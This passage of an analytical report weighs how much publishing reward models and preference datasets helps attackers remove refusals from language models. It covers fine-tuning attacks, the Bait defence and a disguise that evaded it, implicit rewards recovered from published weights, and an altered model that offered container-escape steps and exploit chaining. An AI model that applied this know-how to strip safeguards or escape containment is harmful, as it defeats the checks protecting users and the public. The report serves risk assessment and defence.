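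Their defence, Bait, tests the customer's scoring program while the training is running. The company secretly mixes a few plainly harmful answers, written by another model, with the answers from the model in training. It sends them all to the customer for scoring and calculates

δ = average score of the planted answers − average score of the other answers.

If δ is zero or more, the company treats the reward as harmful and reverses it. Suppose a customer's program gives the planted answers 9, a partly harmful answer 5 and a refusal 1. The planted answers score highest, so the company reverses the reward. The partly harmful answer now counts as −5 and the refusal as −1, so training favours refusing. The company does not train on the planted answers. Reversing a reward, which worries critics of open publication, is a safety measure in this case.

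An honest customer's training should suffer little. If the program awards 1 point for solving a puzzle and the planted answers solve nothing, δ is negative as soon as the model solves any puzzles, and the company leaves the scores unchanged. Early in training, the model may solve none, so every answer scores zero, δ is zero, and the company wrongly reverses the reward. But reversing a set of zeros changes nothing, so a false-alarm rate of about 75% at the start of the experiments did little damage.

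Huang and colleagues tested the Bait defence on their own imitation of a commercial service, since they couldn't change the real one. In their main experiment, a fifth of the training questions were harmful. Training raised the model's harm score from 7% to 29% without Bait but left it at 7% with Bait, and the defended model learned its legitimate task at least as well. On two other tasks, Bait cut the harm score from about 60% to 15% and 22%, though the results varied a lot between runs. Training with Bait took 4% longer and needed 47% more GPU memory.

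They also tried an attacker who knew about the defence and disguised the scores. The disguise raised the share of harmful rewards that escaped detection from about 5% to about 30%, but the model did not become more harmful, because the disguise also spoiled the signal the attacker wanted it to learn from. The researchers leave other ways of evading Bait to future work. Bait also checks only rewards, so it would not catch a customer who submitted innocent-looking questions and answers like those Wang and colleagues made.

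Because a service runs the training and keeps the resulting model on its own computers, it can monitor the scores as they arrive, change its defences overnight and delete a harmful model. The publisher of downloadable weights can do none of this, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model alone and leave Bait out. A service's defences are therefore most useful for models that are not available elsewhere. GPT-OSS, which Huang and colleagues used to attack the commercial service, has open weights, so a customer the service turned away could download it and train it on a rented GPU.

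### What an altered model can do

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues thought the models of the time could do only limited harm, but expected dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biological weapons within a few years. By 2025, Feng and colleagues described open models as approaching the performance of the best closed ones. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that the company took the model's computer security abilities seriously.

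None of the fine-tuning experiments above used a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models are several times that size. As a rough guess, if computing costs rise in proportion to size, Volkov's $2.50 would become about $20 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. The work would also need several GPUs instead of one. Huang and colleagues found that larger models resisted better in their simulated service, where, without any defence, a model with 2 billion parameters reached a harm score of 37% and one with 8 billion reached 11%. But Liu and colleagues got at least 94% compliance from every model they attacked, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size alone is unlikely to be much protection.

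Huang and colleagues asked their altered GPT-OSS how to break out of a container, a sealed-off environment in which companies run software. The original model had refused, but the altered one gave a numbered plan, although the BeaverTails data contained nothing on the subject. The plan was not very good, because its last step, the escape itself, was to "use normal container-escape techniques", which only restated the question. More worryingly, they report that when connected to suitable software tools, the altered model could automatically assemble a chain of code fragments of the kind attackers use to take control of a program.

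This demonstration took place in a laboratory with a fairly small model, but criminals are using AI agents too. Microsoft reports that its threat researchers have seen attackers use an agent to search a public code-sharing site for secret keys that companies had exposed by mistake. That doesn't show that the attackers had removed a model's safety training, and they may not have needed to. Companies' own security staff also routinely search code for exposed keys, so a model with its safety training intact might well help. Removing refusals makes more difference when a request is hard to pass off as legitimate, such as one for help with a particular poison or an attack on a named hospital.

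## What a released reward model or dataset saves an attacker

The third premise, that a release makes harm appreciably easier, depends mainly on how good an attacker's alternatives are, and not at all on what the developer spent on the release.

### Judges, prompts and ordinary models

An attacker who wants a model that no longer refuses can use a general-purpose model as a judge instead of a published reward model. On the safety questions that Malik and colleagues wrote, four such judges from Google and Anthropic were right 88% to 91% of the time. The trained reward model with the best overall score was right on 96.7% of these questions, so it made about a third as many mistakes. All four judges date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

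The extra accuracy may do little to improve training. Malik and colleagues also trained a language model with 17 reward models and found that the results soon levelled off as the reward models' benchmark scores rose. Reward models with overall scores from 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models.

Malik and colleagues also found a problem that could easily affect an attacker who downloads a reward model. When the reward model and the language model being trained came from different starting models, training often failed to improve the language model, even with a reward model near the top of the benchmark. They advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself. Their experiments concerned ordinary training, and a mismatch doesn't always make training fail, since the BeaverTails classifier worked on both of the model families that Feng and colleagues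 attacked. But the judge in the Microsoft study worked on six families, so a judge model may be more dependable than a reward model, as well as easier to obtain.

A published dataset also supplies prompts, but these save an attacker very little. The Microsoft team needed only one mild prompt, and anyone can write one.

An attacker may not even need to ask a model for a verdict. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, calculated a reward from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to each word of an answer, without training the model to judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reward picked the better answer in 91.2% of the safety comparisons on another benchmark, against 95.7% for a Skywork reward model. When asked for a verdict in words, the same Qwen model was correct 76% to 86% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that any model trained to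 predict the next word contains such a reward. However, they tested a model already trained as an assistant, so its judgement about safety may have come partly from its developer's safety training.

### Altered models in circulation

Someone who would rather download an altered model has thousands to choose from. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, and 178 datasets classified as malicious. There were also 8,164 compressed copies of the models, most of them in formats that run on ordinary computers. These figures count entries, and several entries can contain the same model. The totals are approximate because a language model did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

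*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the same site. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a typical one had far fewer, because a single model with 20 million accounted for about a ninth of the total. That model was Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter base model, which never had safety training to remove. The study evidently used a broader definition than 10a Labs, so the two totals are not comparable.

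Most of the recent growth in models altered to suppress refusal did not depend on published reward models. In late 2025 a free program automated a method that suppresses refusal by editing a model's parameters, without a reward model or preference labels. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. By early 2026 the program accounted for 54% of new ones.

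Altered models are imperfect substitutes. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey in which such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, well below the rates in the best fine-tuning experiments. About 41% of the entries 10a Labs found have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so someone who wants a much more capable model has fewer to choose from.

### The reward inside two published models

Publishing a language model from before and after preference training reveals an implicit reward, even if the developer withholds the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the formula for the optimally trained model:

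r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x).

Anyone with the models from before (π_ref) and after (π) training can compute the first term, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The second term depends only on the question x, so it cancels out when someone compares two answers to x.

The earlier example of a request for help with a crime shows how this works. The table gives the shares of three replies before and after normal training at β = 1.

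| Reply | Share before | Share after | Log of the ratio | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 89.9% | 0.59 | 2 |
| Vague answer | 40% | 9.74% | −1.41 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 0.329% | −3.41 | −2 |

Each figure in the fourth column is 1.41 below the original reward. That difference is the term that depends only on the question, so the 2-point gaps between replies are unchanged. Someone who didn't know β would recover the rewards on an unknown scale, but that would hardly matter, since anyone who trains with a reward has to choose the strength of the penalty anyway.

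*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) extends the result beyond DPO, proving that the same calculation recovers whatever reward produced the trained model, again apart from a term that depends only on the question. A company that trains a model with a private reward model and publishes the weights from before and after training could therefore reveal an approximation of the private scores. Zhou and colleagues reversed this kind of implicit reward in their shortcut. *RFG* (2025) uses one legitimately, to guide language models that produce text by gradually filling in masked words.

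The recovery is exact only under conditions that real training seldom meets. The formula describes a model that has reached the optimum, which training may not reach. It also requires the exact model from which preference training began. Many developers publish a base model and a finished assistant with several kinds of training in between, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities reflects all of that training. *Reward Bias Substitution* also excludes variants of DPO that don't compare the model with a starting version.

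A further condition is that the model can represent any pattern of probabilities, which no real model can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The model has only one adjustable parameter, and most of the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst. Even with unlimited data and no labelling errors, DPO teaches the model to prefer the second-best answer to the best, and the implicit reward ranks them in the same wrong order. A model with billions of parameters is much more flexible, but it can have the same problem to some degree.

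Implicit rewards also generalize less well to unfamiliar data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data. The two kinds were about equally accurate on data similar to the training data. On other data, the explicit reward model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

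*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to a reliance on particular words. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of another with the same meaning unchanged, or may even lower it. In the paper's tests, implicit rewards did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

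A few points of reward accuracy can make a larger difference in training. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model that had already been through DPO and trained it for two more rounds, once using the implicit reward and once using the explicit one. Before this training, a grader preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 10.1% of the time. The implicit reward raised this to 11.1% and the explicit reward to 13.9%. Both rewards came from the same public dataset, and the aim was to follow ordinary instructions, so the result is not direct evidence about harmful training. But it suggests that a separate reward model can be useful even when the versions of a language model from before and after DPO are both public.

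### The $600,000 dataset

Anthropic said the crowdwork to collect its dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attempt. With engineers' time and the cost of training and running the models, the total was at least $600,000. Anthropic gave this expense as a reason to publish the data, since many researchers could not afford to collect their own. It also acknowledged that someone could use the data to train harmful models.

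Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 in all and used no published preference data, so Anthropic's dataset could have saved them at most that sum. The dataset cost $600,000 to make, but its release would save that much only for an attacker who had no choice but to collect a similar one. For a popular model that somebody has already altered, the release saves an attacker nothing, because the altered model is free to download.

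A reward model might still be cheaper to run than a judge model, which often writes an explanation before giving a score. Suppose an attack needs 20,000 scores and the judge reads and writes a total of 1,000 tokens for each. At $1 per million tokens, the judging costs $20. A reward model that cost nothing to run would save the attacker that $20 and perhaps some time.

The comparison so far assumes that the substitutes produce equally useful models, but published material could help an attacker make a better model for the same money. Reinforcement learning preserved most of a model's ability both with the BeaverTails classifier and with a judge model. The two were never compared in the same experiment, so it isn't clear which would give an attacker the more useful model.

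None of these studies directly measures what a released reward model saves an attacker. A direct test would give two groups of equally skilled people the same language model and budget, but let only one group use published reward models and preference data. Specialists would then judge how useful the resulting models were, since a harmfulness score doesn't measure usefulness. Until someone reports such a test, the estimate that the saving is small rests on comparisons between studies that used different models, questions and graders. The estimate is still fairly secure for removing refusals, because the alternatives cost so little that the saving would be small even if the estimate were far off.

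### Where the saving could be large

A release can save an attacker nearly the full cost of rebuilding it if no substitute can do the same job. This requires labels that contain information a judge model lacks and an attacker can't easily check.

Anthropic's expensive dataset doesn't clearly meet this condition. Some workers asked the models how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Anthropic was not sure that those workers knew enough chemistry to evaluate the answers. It suggested asking organisations with specialist knowledge to do such tests. Specialists' labels would be more useful to developers and much harder for an attacker to replace. The attacker would have to pay chemists to grade the recipes, and few would agree to do that for a stranger.

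Released measurements of human behaviour may also save an attacker money. The 56,283 conversations behind the political persuasion reward model lasted about nine minutes each, or roughly 8,400 hours in total. At $20 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid some of its workers, the participants' time alone would cost about $170,000. The team withheld the conversations, but publishing them could have saved a propagandist most of that sum.

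| Goal | Cost of rebuilding the release | Cheapest alternative | Most a release could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular model that no longer refuses | $600,000 or more | A free download | Nothing |
| The same for a model that nobody has altered | $600,000 or more | Less than $200 in 2023 | Less than $200 |
| A reward based on measured changes of opinion | About $170,000 in participants' time | Depends on how well a judge model can guess | Up to about $170,000 |

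The figure in the last row would shrink to almost nothing if a judge model could match a reward model trained on the data at predicting which reply would change someone's mind. A developer could check this before publishing by holding out some of the labels, training a reward model on the rest, and comparing how well it and a strong judge model predict the held-out labels. If the judge did as well, the release would add little to what an attacker could already get from the judge.

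A model's reward can also be useful for tasks the model cannot do itself. Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones more than 99% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route. This reward would save little work, because a short program can check a route instantly. The saving would be greatest for answers that are hard both to produce and to check, such as laboratory protocols that take weeks to try.

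### Unskilled users

Saving even $200 or a few hours could matter to someone with little money or skill, and there is good evidence that convenience affects use. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began several months before automation raised the supply of altered models and coincided with improvements to a service that makes them easy to install. Developers seem to have responded more to easy installation than to a wider choice of models.

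A reward model is less convenient for an attacker than a finished model, because someone must first use it to train a model or select answers. A person who can do that can probably also set up a judge model instead. Unskilled people would benefit mainly if someone more skilled used the reward model and shared the result, but hundreds of people already share altered models without the help of a released reward model. A reward model released with a program that applies it automatically would save an attacker more, although most of the saving would come from the program.

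### Many releases together

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate, and this concern is harder to answer. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and each of 20 releases cuts the remaining cost by a tenth. No single release looks decisive, but together they reduce the cost to about $12,000.

If an attacker can use a reward model, a safety classifier or a judge model for the same job, withholding only one of them achieves nothing. A reviewer who considers them one at a time will therefore approve all three, even if withholding all three would have made the attack harder.

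Preference datasets can complement one another. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public datasets, one of which helped more with safety and the other with factual accuracy. Training on both gave a higher average score than training on either alone, for every starting model they used. Both datasets were general-purpose, but specialist datasets might also be more useful combined, to researchers and attackers alike.

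The warning is a good reason to review related releases as a group. For the removal of refusals, however, the group would have to include open-weight judge models and thousands of altered models, and nobody can recall the copies. Restricting the next reward model would not make refusals as hard to remove as they once were. Early restrictions make more sense for specialist labels and scarce measurements, because they could still take effect before substitutes are available. None of these studies measures how savings from successive releases accumulate, so the 10% in the example is only an illustration.

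### If the substitutes disappear

Substitutes available today might disappear, while a published reward model would remain in circulation. Commercial providers can block people who use their models to judge harmful answers, and websites can delete altered models. A cautious developer might therefore want to withhold a reward model even if releasing it would add no risk now.

Deletion has not worked well so far. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but the researchers report that other copies of its models survive elsewhere. Action against these few accounts would have more effect than pursuing the thousand or more people who alter the originals, though anyone who has kept a copy could still upload it again.

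Developers could also protect new models against training, so that the older, altered ones gradually fall behind. The mathematical limit behind Token Buncher, one such protection, applies whatever reward the attacker uses, so a model protected this way should resist training with a published reward model as well as training with a judge.

Reward models may also become less useful over time, since they often work poorly with language models from other families. Preference datasets stay useful longer because someone can use them to train a new reward model on a newer base model. If substitutes did become scarce, a dataset published today would probably help an attacker more than a reward model published with it.

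Attackers who want to remove refusals are unlikely to run out of substitutes for a released reward model or dataset as long as there are models worth altering. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a capable open-weight model to train probably also has a usable judge, because the same model can serve as both.

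## What openness gives researchers, and how developers have decided

The fourth premise compares the harm that withholding would prevent with the research it would prevent. The lost research is the counterpart of marginal risk, because it includes only work that researchers could not have done with other material. How much is lost also depends on how a developer withholds. A developer can keep a reward model private but let outsiders send it answers and receive scores, or it can give copies to vetted researchers. Some studies would still be possible under either arrangement.

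### What reward models have learned

A reward model can pass its faults on to the chatbot it trains, and the chatbot's users never see the scores. Christian and colleagues found one such fault when they examined the lowest scores from ten open reward models. Visitors to a public ranking website had ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 things, people and ideas, but the models ranked the phrase about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect harmlessness training is the cause, since a model that learns to avoid offensive text may also learn to penalise any mention of a group that people often insult.

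For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, much the same team then trained its own reward models on two public preference datasets. With identical data and training, reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Removing most of this difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training. A developer who picks a starting model for its test scores therefore also picks some of the reward model's values.

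Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured what a single dataset had taught a reward model. OpenAssistant, an open project, had published one reward model trained without Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and another trained with them. The researchers ran both on all 160,800 pairs. They had a version of GPT-4 mark each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and sexual content, and then fitted the equation

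score = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error.

Each f is 1 if the text has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a baseline for the prompt. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. Training with Anthropic's data changed these estimates in the way Anthropic intended. For harmlessness, β was −0.85 in the model trained without the data and 2.09 in the one trained with it. For eloquence, it fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

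The model trained on the data still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of the pairs. In 8% of them, the model that had never seen the data agreed with the human label and the trained one did not. Some of these mismatches probably come from errors in the labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 86% of cases where both models did, but in only 34% of cases where neither did. GPT-4 is not a neutral judge, and Revel and colleagues found that some feature labels changed when a different model did the labelling. Still, the result fits the messy labels that Chehbouni and colleagues found in the same data.

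### Tracing behaviour to single pairs

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, studied the next stage, in which preference data shape a language model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained one copy with direct preference optimization (DPO) and another by reinforcement learning with a published reward model.

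After training, the models missed immoral acts about 39% of the time, down from 57%, but they did worse on three other tests. The share of stereotyped statements they agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%. Their accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by a quarter, and they revealed 12% more of the private information users had asked them to protect. Imitating the preferred answers caused most of the increase in stereotyping. The researchers suspect that comparisons for helpfulness teach a model to agree with whatever the user says.

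To find the pairs responsible, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a test example z′ would change if a training example z had counted for more:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the model's error, ∇L is its gradient (how the error changes as each parameter changes), and H describes how the gradient itself changes. A positive result means z makes the error on z′ larger. H is far too big to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers used an approximation. One of the pairs they examined for bias had a question about whether blonde people are really dumb and an answer that begins by saying some stereotypes are well-founded. A developer could use such estimates to decide which pairs to remove. The researchers judged the estimates for individual pairs mainly by whether they matched human intuition, so a high estimate is a reason to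 inspect a pair but doesn't prove that it did damage.

### Defences that need harmful examples

The harmful answers in BeaverTails, which other researchers have used to imitate attackers, also helped its creators build a defence. Ji and colleagues used their separate scores for helpfulness, R, and harm, C, to train a 7-billion-parameter language model called Alpaca. C is above zero for unsafe answers, and the training aimed to solve

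minimise over the model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: average of −R + λC.

Training increases λ, the weight on harm, while the model's answers are unsafe on average, and reduces it once they are safe so that helpfulness matters more again. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 86% of comparisons for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness. When the team trained on a single ranking that mixed the two qualities, the figures were 65% and 69%. That version also used a different training method, so separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness may not explain the whole gap.

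The defence also depended on an earlier release, because Ji and colleagues had adapted most of their questions from Anthropic's and published them again.

### Whether managed access would have sufficed

The last two columns of the table are inferences from the methods of each study.

| Study | Material needed | Would a scoring service have sufficed? | Would copies for vetted researchers have sufficed? |
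|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Ten reward models | For one-word replies only | Yes |
| *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* | Two preference datasets and several language models | No | Yes, but not for publishing the new reward models |
| Revel and colleagues | A preference dataset and two reward models | Yes, if the dataset was available too | Yes |
| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju | A preference dataset, a reward model and language models | No | Yes |
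| Ji and colleagues | Anthropic's questions | No | Only with permission to republish them |

Researchers could have done fairly little of this work with a service that returns only scores. Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-word reply, about 1.8 million scores per question across the ten models, and a service might have limited that. Their search for longer replies used gradients, as influence functions do, and such a service doesn't provide gradients.

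Nearly every study could technically have used copies released only to vetted researchers, but finding someone to do the vetting is harder. The ten reward models in Christian and colleagues' audit came from five developers, three of them listed under what look like personal usernames. Someone who publishes a reward model as a side project is unlikely to check applicants' identities, and would probably release it openly or keep it private. Vetting also makes it harder to build on earlier work. Anthropic, for example, would have had to decide whether to admit a university group in Beijing, and then whether to let that group republish the questions.

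Revel and colleagues relied on managed access for part of their study. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program paid for their use of GPT-4 and permitted the queries they needed, which included a great deal of offensive text. One of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so their experience may not be typical. They suspected that GPT-4 and the reward model disagreed with the same human labels because both had learned from similar text, but they could not test this because they had no access to the models' original training data.

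Withholding a dataset hinders both researchers and attackers less when they can use a substitute. If one more general-purpose preference dataset had stayed private, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju could have used another. Withholding harms research most when researchers need to check the withheld material itself. Anthropic's preference comparisons had 108,000 downloads from Hugging Face in one month in mid-2024, and 330,000 the month before. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one program can fetch the same file many times. Still, an error in such a popular dataset can spread to many models, and auditing a different dataset would not reveal it.

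### Anthropic's decision in 2022

When Anthropic decided to publish its collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, it also published its reasons, with five points on each side.

In favour of release, the paper argued that openness about such tests would help everyone fix failures faster. Researchers could use the data to build safety classifiers, automate the search for weaknesses and study how attacks fare against larger models. An existing public set of about 5,000 hostile conversations with chatbots provided a precedent, and it seemed widely used and useful. Anthropic's collection was several times larger, involved more capable models and came with ratings that made it easier to search. Finally, few others could afford to collect such data.

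The first argument against releasing the data was that people could use it to "explicitly train harmful agents". They could also pick out the nastiest examples to give Anthropic bad press. Reading the conversations could upset people, and the filter might have missed some personal information. The data might also reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit in systems already in use.

Anthropic consulted academic experts and one representative from each of three companies that were deploying language models. They generally thought publishing the data would do more good than harm, and Anthropic agreed. But it wrote that it had made the decision "in a vacuum" and had probably missed important views from other disciplines and the public. It would have preferred to discuss such releases in a neutral forum. The people it consulted were the kind who would benefit from the data, and no one in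 the account represented people whom a harmful model might hurt.

Anthropic cited GPT-4chan as evidence that misuse was realistic. An independent researcher had trained this language model in June 2022 on posts from a notoriously racist message board. The example supports the worry by showing how easily one person can turn public text into a harmful model, but it also weakens the case against release, because the researcher needed nothing from Anthropic. The published list includes no estimate of how much easier the release would make such projects, and in 2022 there was little research on which to base one.

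Anthropic described removing data only for privacy reasons. It used an automatic filter to find addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, had staff check a sample of the results, and deleted the matches. The model had made up some of these details, and Anthropic redacted one name and address even after confirming that the address did not exist. It did not describe removing the conversations most useful for training a harmful model.

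The fear of exposing weaknesses in working systems has mostly faded. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large language models on older public collections of harmful questions. Every model gave harmful answers less than 7% of the time to questions from BeaverTails, many of which derive from Anthropic's. The test may understate how often the full transcripts could draw harmful answers, because it used single questions, whereas Anthropic's workers held longer conversations. Newer models' resistance to the questions also doesn't stop anyone from training a model on the harmful answers.

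### What a licence can prevent

Ji and colleagues faced a similar choice a year later and gave a similar warning, writing that they had "no desire to witness any regression of human progress" through misuse of their data. A committee at Peking University reviewed the project, but it can't supervise how people use the data once they download it.

BeaverTails has a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and share the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. It does not prohibit harmful use. A hobbyist who trained a malicious model on BeaverTails and gave it away with proper credit might break other laws but would probably not breach the licence. The paper condemns misuse, but this condemnation is not part of the licence terms.

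A fraudster who sold access to such a model would breach the licence, but to enforce it, Ji and colleagues would have to identify the seller and show that the model was trained on the dataset. The restriction also binds law-abiding companies that want to train a commercial safety filter on the data. The original questions remain available elsewhere, because Anthropic published them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

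An agreement written specifically about misuse can at least prohibit it explicitly. Diao and colleagues require people to accept a responsible-use policy before obtaining their collection of harmful prompts, and limit its use to academic research. Accepting the policy doesn't verify who someone is, and it doesn't let the researchers recall copies that are passed on. Diao and colleagues also report filtering out unsafe, highly sensitive or illegal content. The remaining prompts were evidently still effective, since those in the harder of the two sets drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time. Safety tests need prompts that can elicit harmful answers, which limits how much a filter can remove.

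### How developers decide now

Developers still commonly publish preference data in full, as recent releases from NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI show. HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) allows commercial use, which BeaverTails forbids.

Researchers often have to state a view on misuse when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for data or models with "a high risk for misuse". The examples listed are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, but not reward models or preference data. NeurIPS recommends usage rules or safety filters for risky models, but acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and that many papers don't need them.

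In seven papers on reward models or human preferences from March 2025 to November 2026, the researchers answered that the question did not apply and explained why only briefly. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) states that its models "have no such potential for misuse". *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) each state that the paper "poses no such risks", and *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports identifying none. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) is slightly more careful, saying only that the researchers do not anticipate a high risk.

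Two of the seven justify the answer by what they release. *SPRM* (2026) says that its submission includes no new high-risk generative model or scraped dataset, which closely follows the conference's examples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) releases analysis code, an artificial preference dataset and some numerical summaries. It does not redistribute the reward model it studied, which was already public.

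Seven papers are too few to represent the field, and their answers may well be right, since a typical reward model saves an attacker little work. But "no potential for misuse" is too strong a claim about something anyone can reverse, and none of the explanations compares the release with an attacker's alternatives. A checklist that named reward models and preference data might prompt researchers to make that comparison.

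Restrictions on access don't always reflect concern about misuse. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), a dataset for testing how reliably judges rank AI agents that repair their own mistakes, has a small open version and restricts access to some of the full records. The researchers list these controls as safeguards but say the release is not a high-risk generative model. Other listed measures are meant to stop people from gaming the test. The researchers also withhold some judges' outputs because those are proprietary. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld the political conversations from their study for privacy.

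Companies that keep their reward models private seldom have to explain why. In 2025 Christian and colleagues wrote that no major company or non-profit laboratory had openly released one, though NVIDIA has since published the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Super. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju note that OpenAI and Meta used proprietary datasets with additional safety labels to train their models. Meta may have kept its labels private because they are expensive and competitors could use them. A general fear of misuse was probably not the reason, since Meta let anyone download the resulting language models.

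Anthropic described a further motive in 2022, writing that most organisations have strong incentives not to share what they learn from attacking their own systems. Records of these attacks contain offensive material and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about a company's products. A company with any of these motives would keep its data private even if it thought publication was safe, so its decision not to publish is weak evidence that the data are dangerous.

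## How the life sciences limit dangerous publications

When Anthropic decided in 2022 to publish its records of attempts to provoke harmful answers from its models, it wished there were a neutral forum for such decisions. American biologists have had something close to one since 2004, a panel of outside experts that advises the government on research that others could misuse. The panel cannot stop a publication. In its best-known case, it advised two journals to remove details from papers on bird flu, then reversed the advice about four months later. Since then, the US government has mostly tried to control which experiments it pays for, while scientists have looked for ways to share hazardous results with only some people.

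### Mousepox and the Fink report

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper about an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone who obtained smallpox might be able to alter it to defeat the vaccine. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the argument that followed. Critics thought the information could only endanger people. The Australian government concluded that publishing was safer, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Some experts thought the paper had been useful because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

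Another team at the same institution objected that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If they were right, the time to act was before the work began. By the time a paper reaches a journal, several people know the result and the researchers have strong career reasons to publish.

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, recommended that experts discuss seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out or published them in full. These included attempts to make a vaccine ineffective or to help a disease spread. The report came from a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, which preferred to let scientists and journals decide what to publish, without government control. The committee also called for an advisory board, and the government created the National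 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year.

In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing what it called dual-use research of concern. It defined this as research that experts could reasonably expect to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The word "directly" narrows the definition, because almost any discovery about a disease could help an attacker indirectly. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response to its proposal in late 2011, when it had to judge two papers.

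### The bird flu papers

By then, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in people. The US government had funded the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

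In December 2011, the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the papers only after removing the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024), the board thought the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The US health department agreed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request to remove details unprecedented in scientific research.

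The board wanted to publish the finding that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, but withhold the details of how to make it do so. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that people with a legitimate need were still supposed to get those details. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, in many countries, and then send them the details securely.

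A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 ended with 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The US government then asked the board to review the papers again. Over two days in March, its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the researchers and considered unpublished data on the spread of the virus, as well as classified security information. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had made some scientific clarifications.

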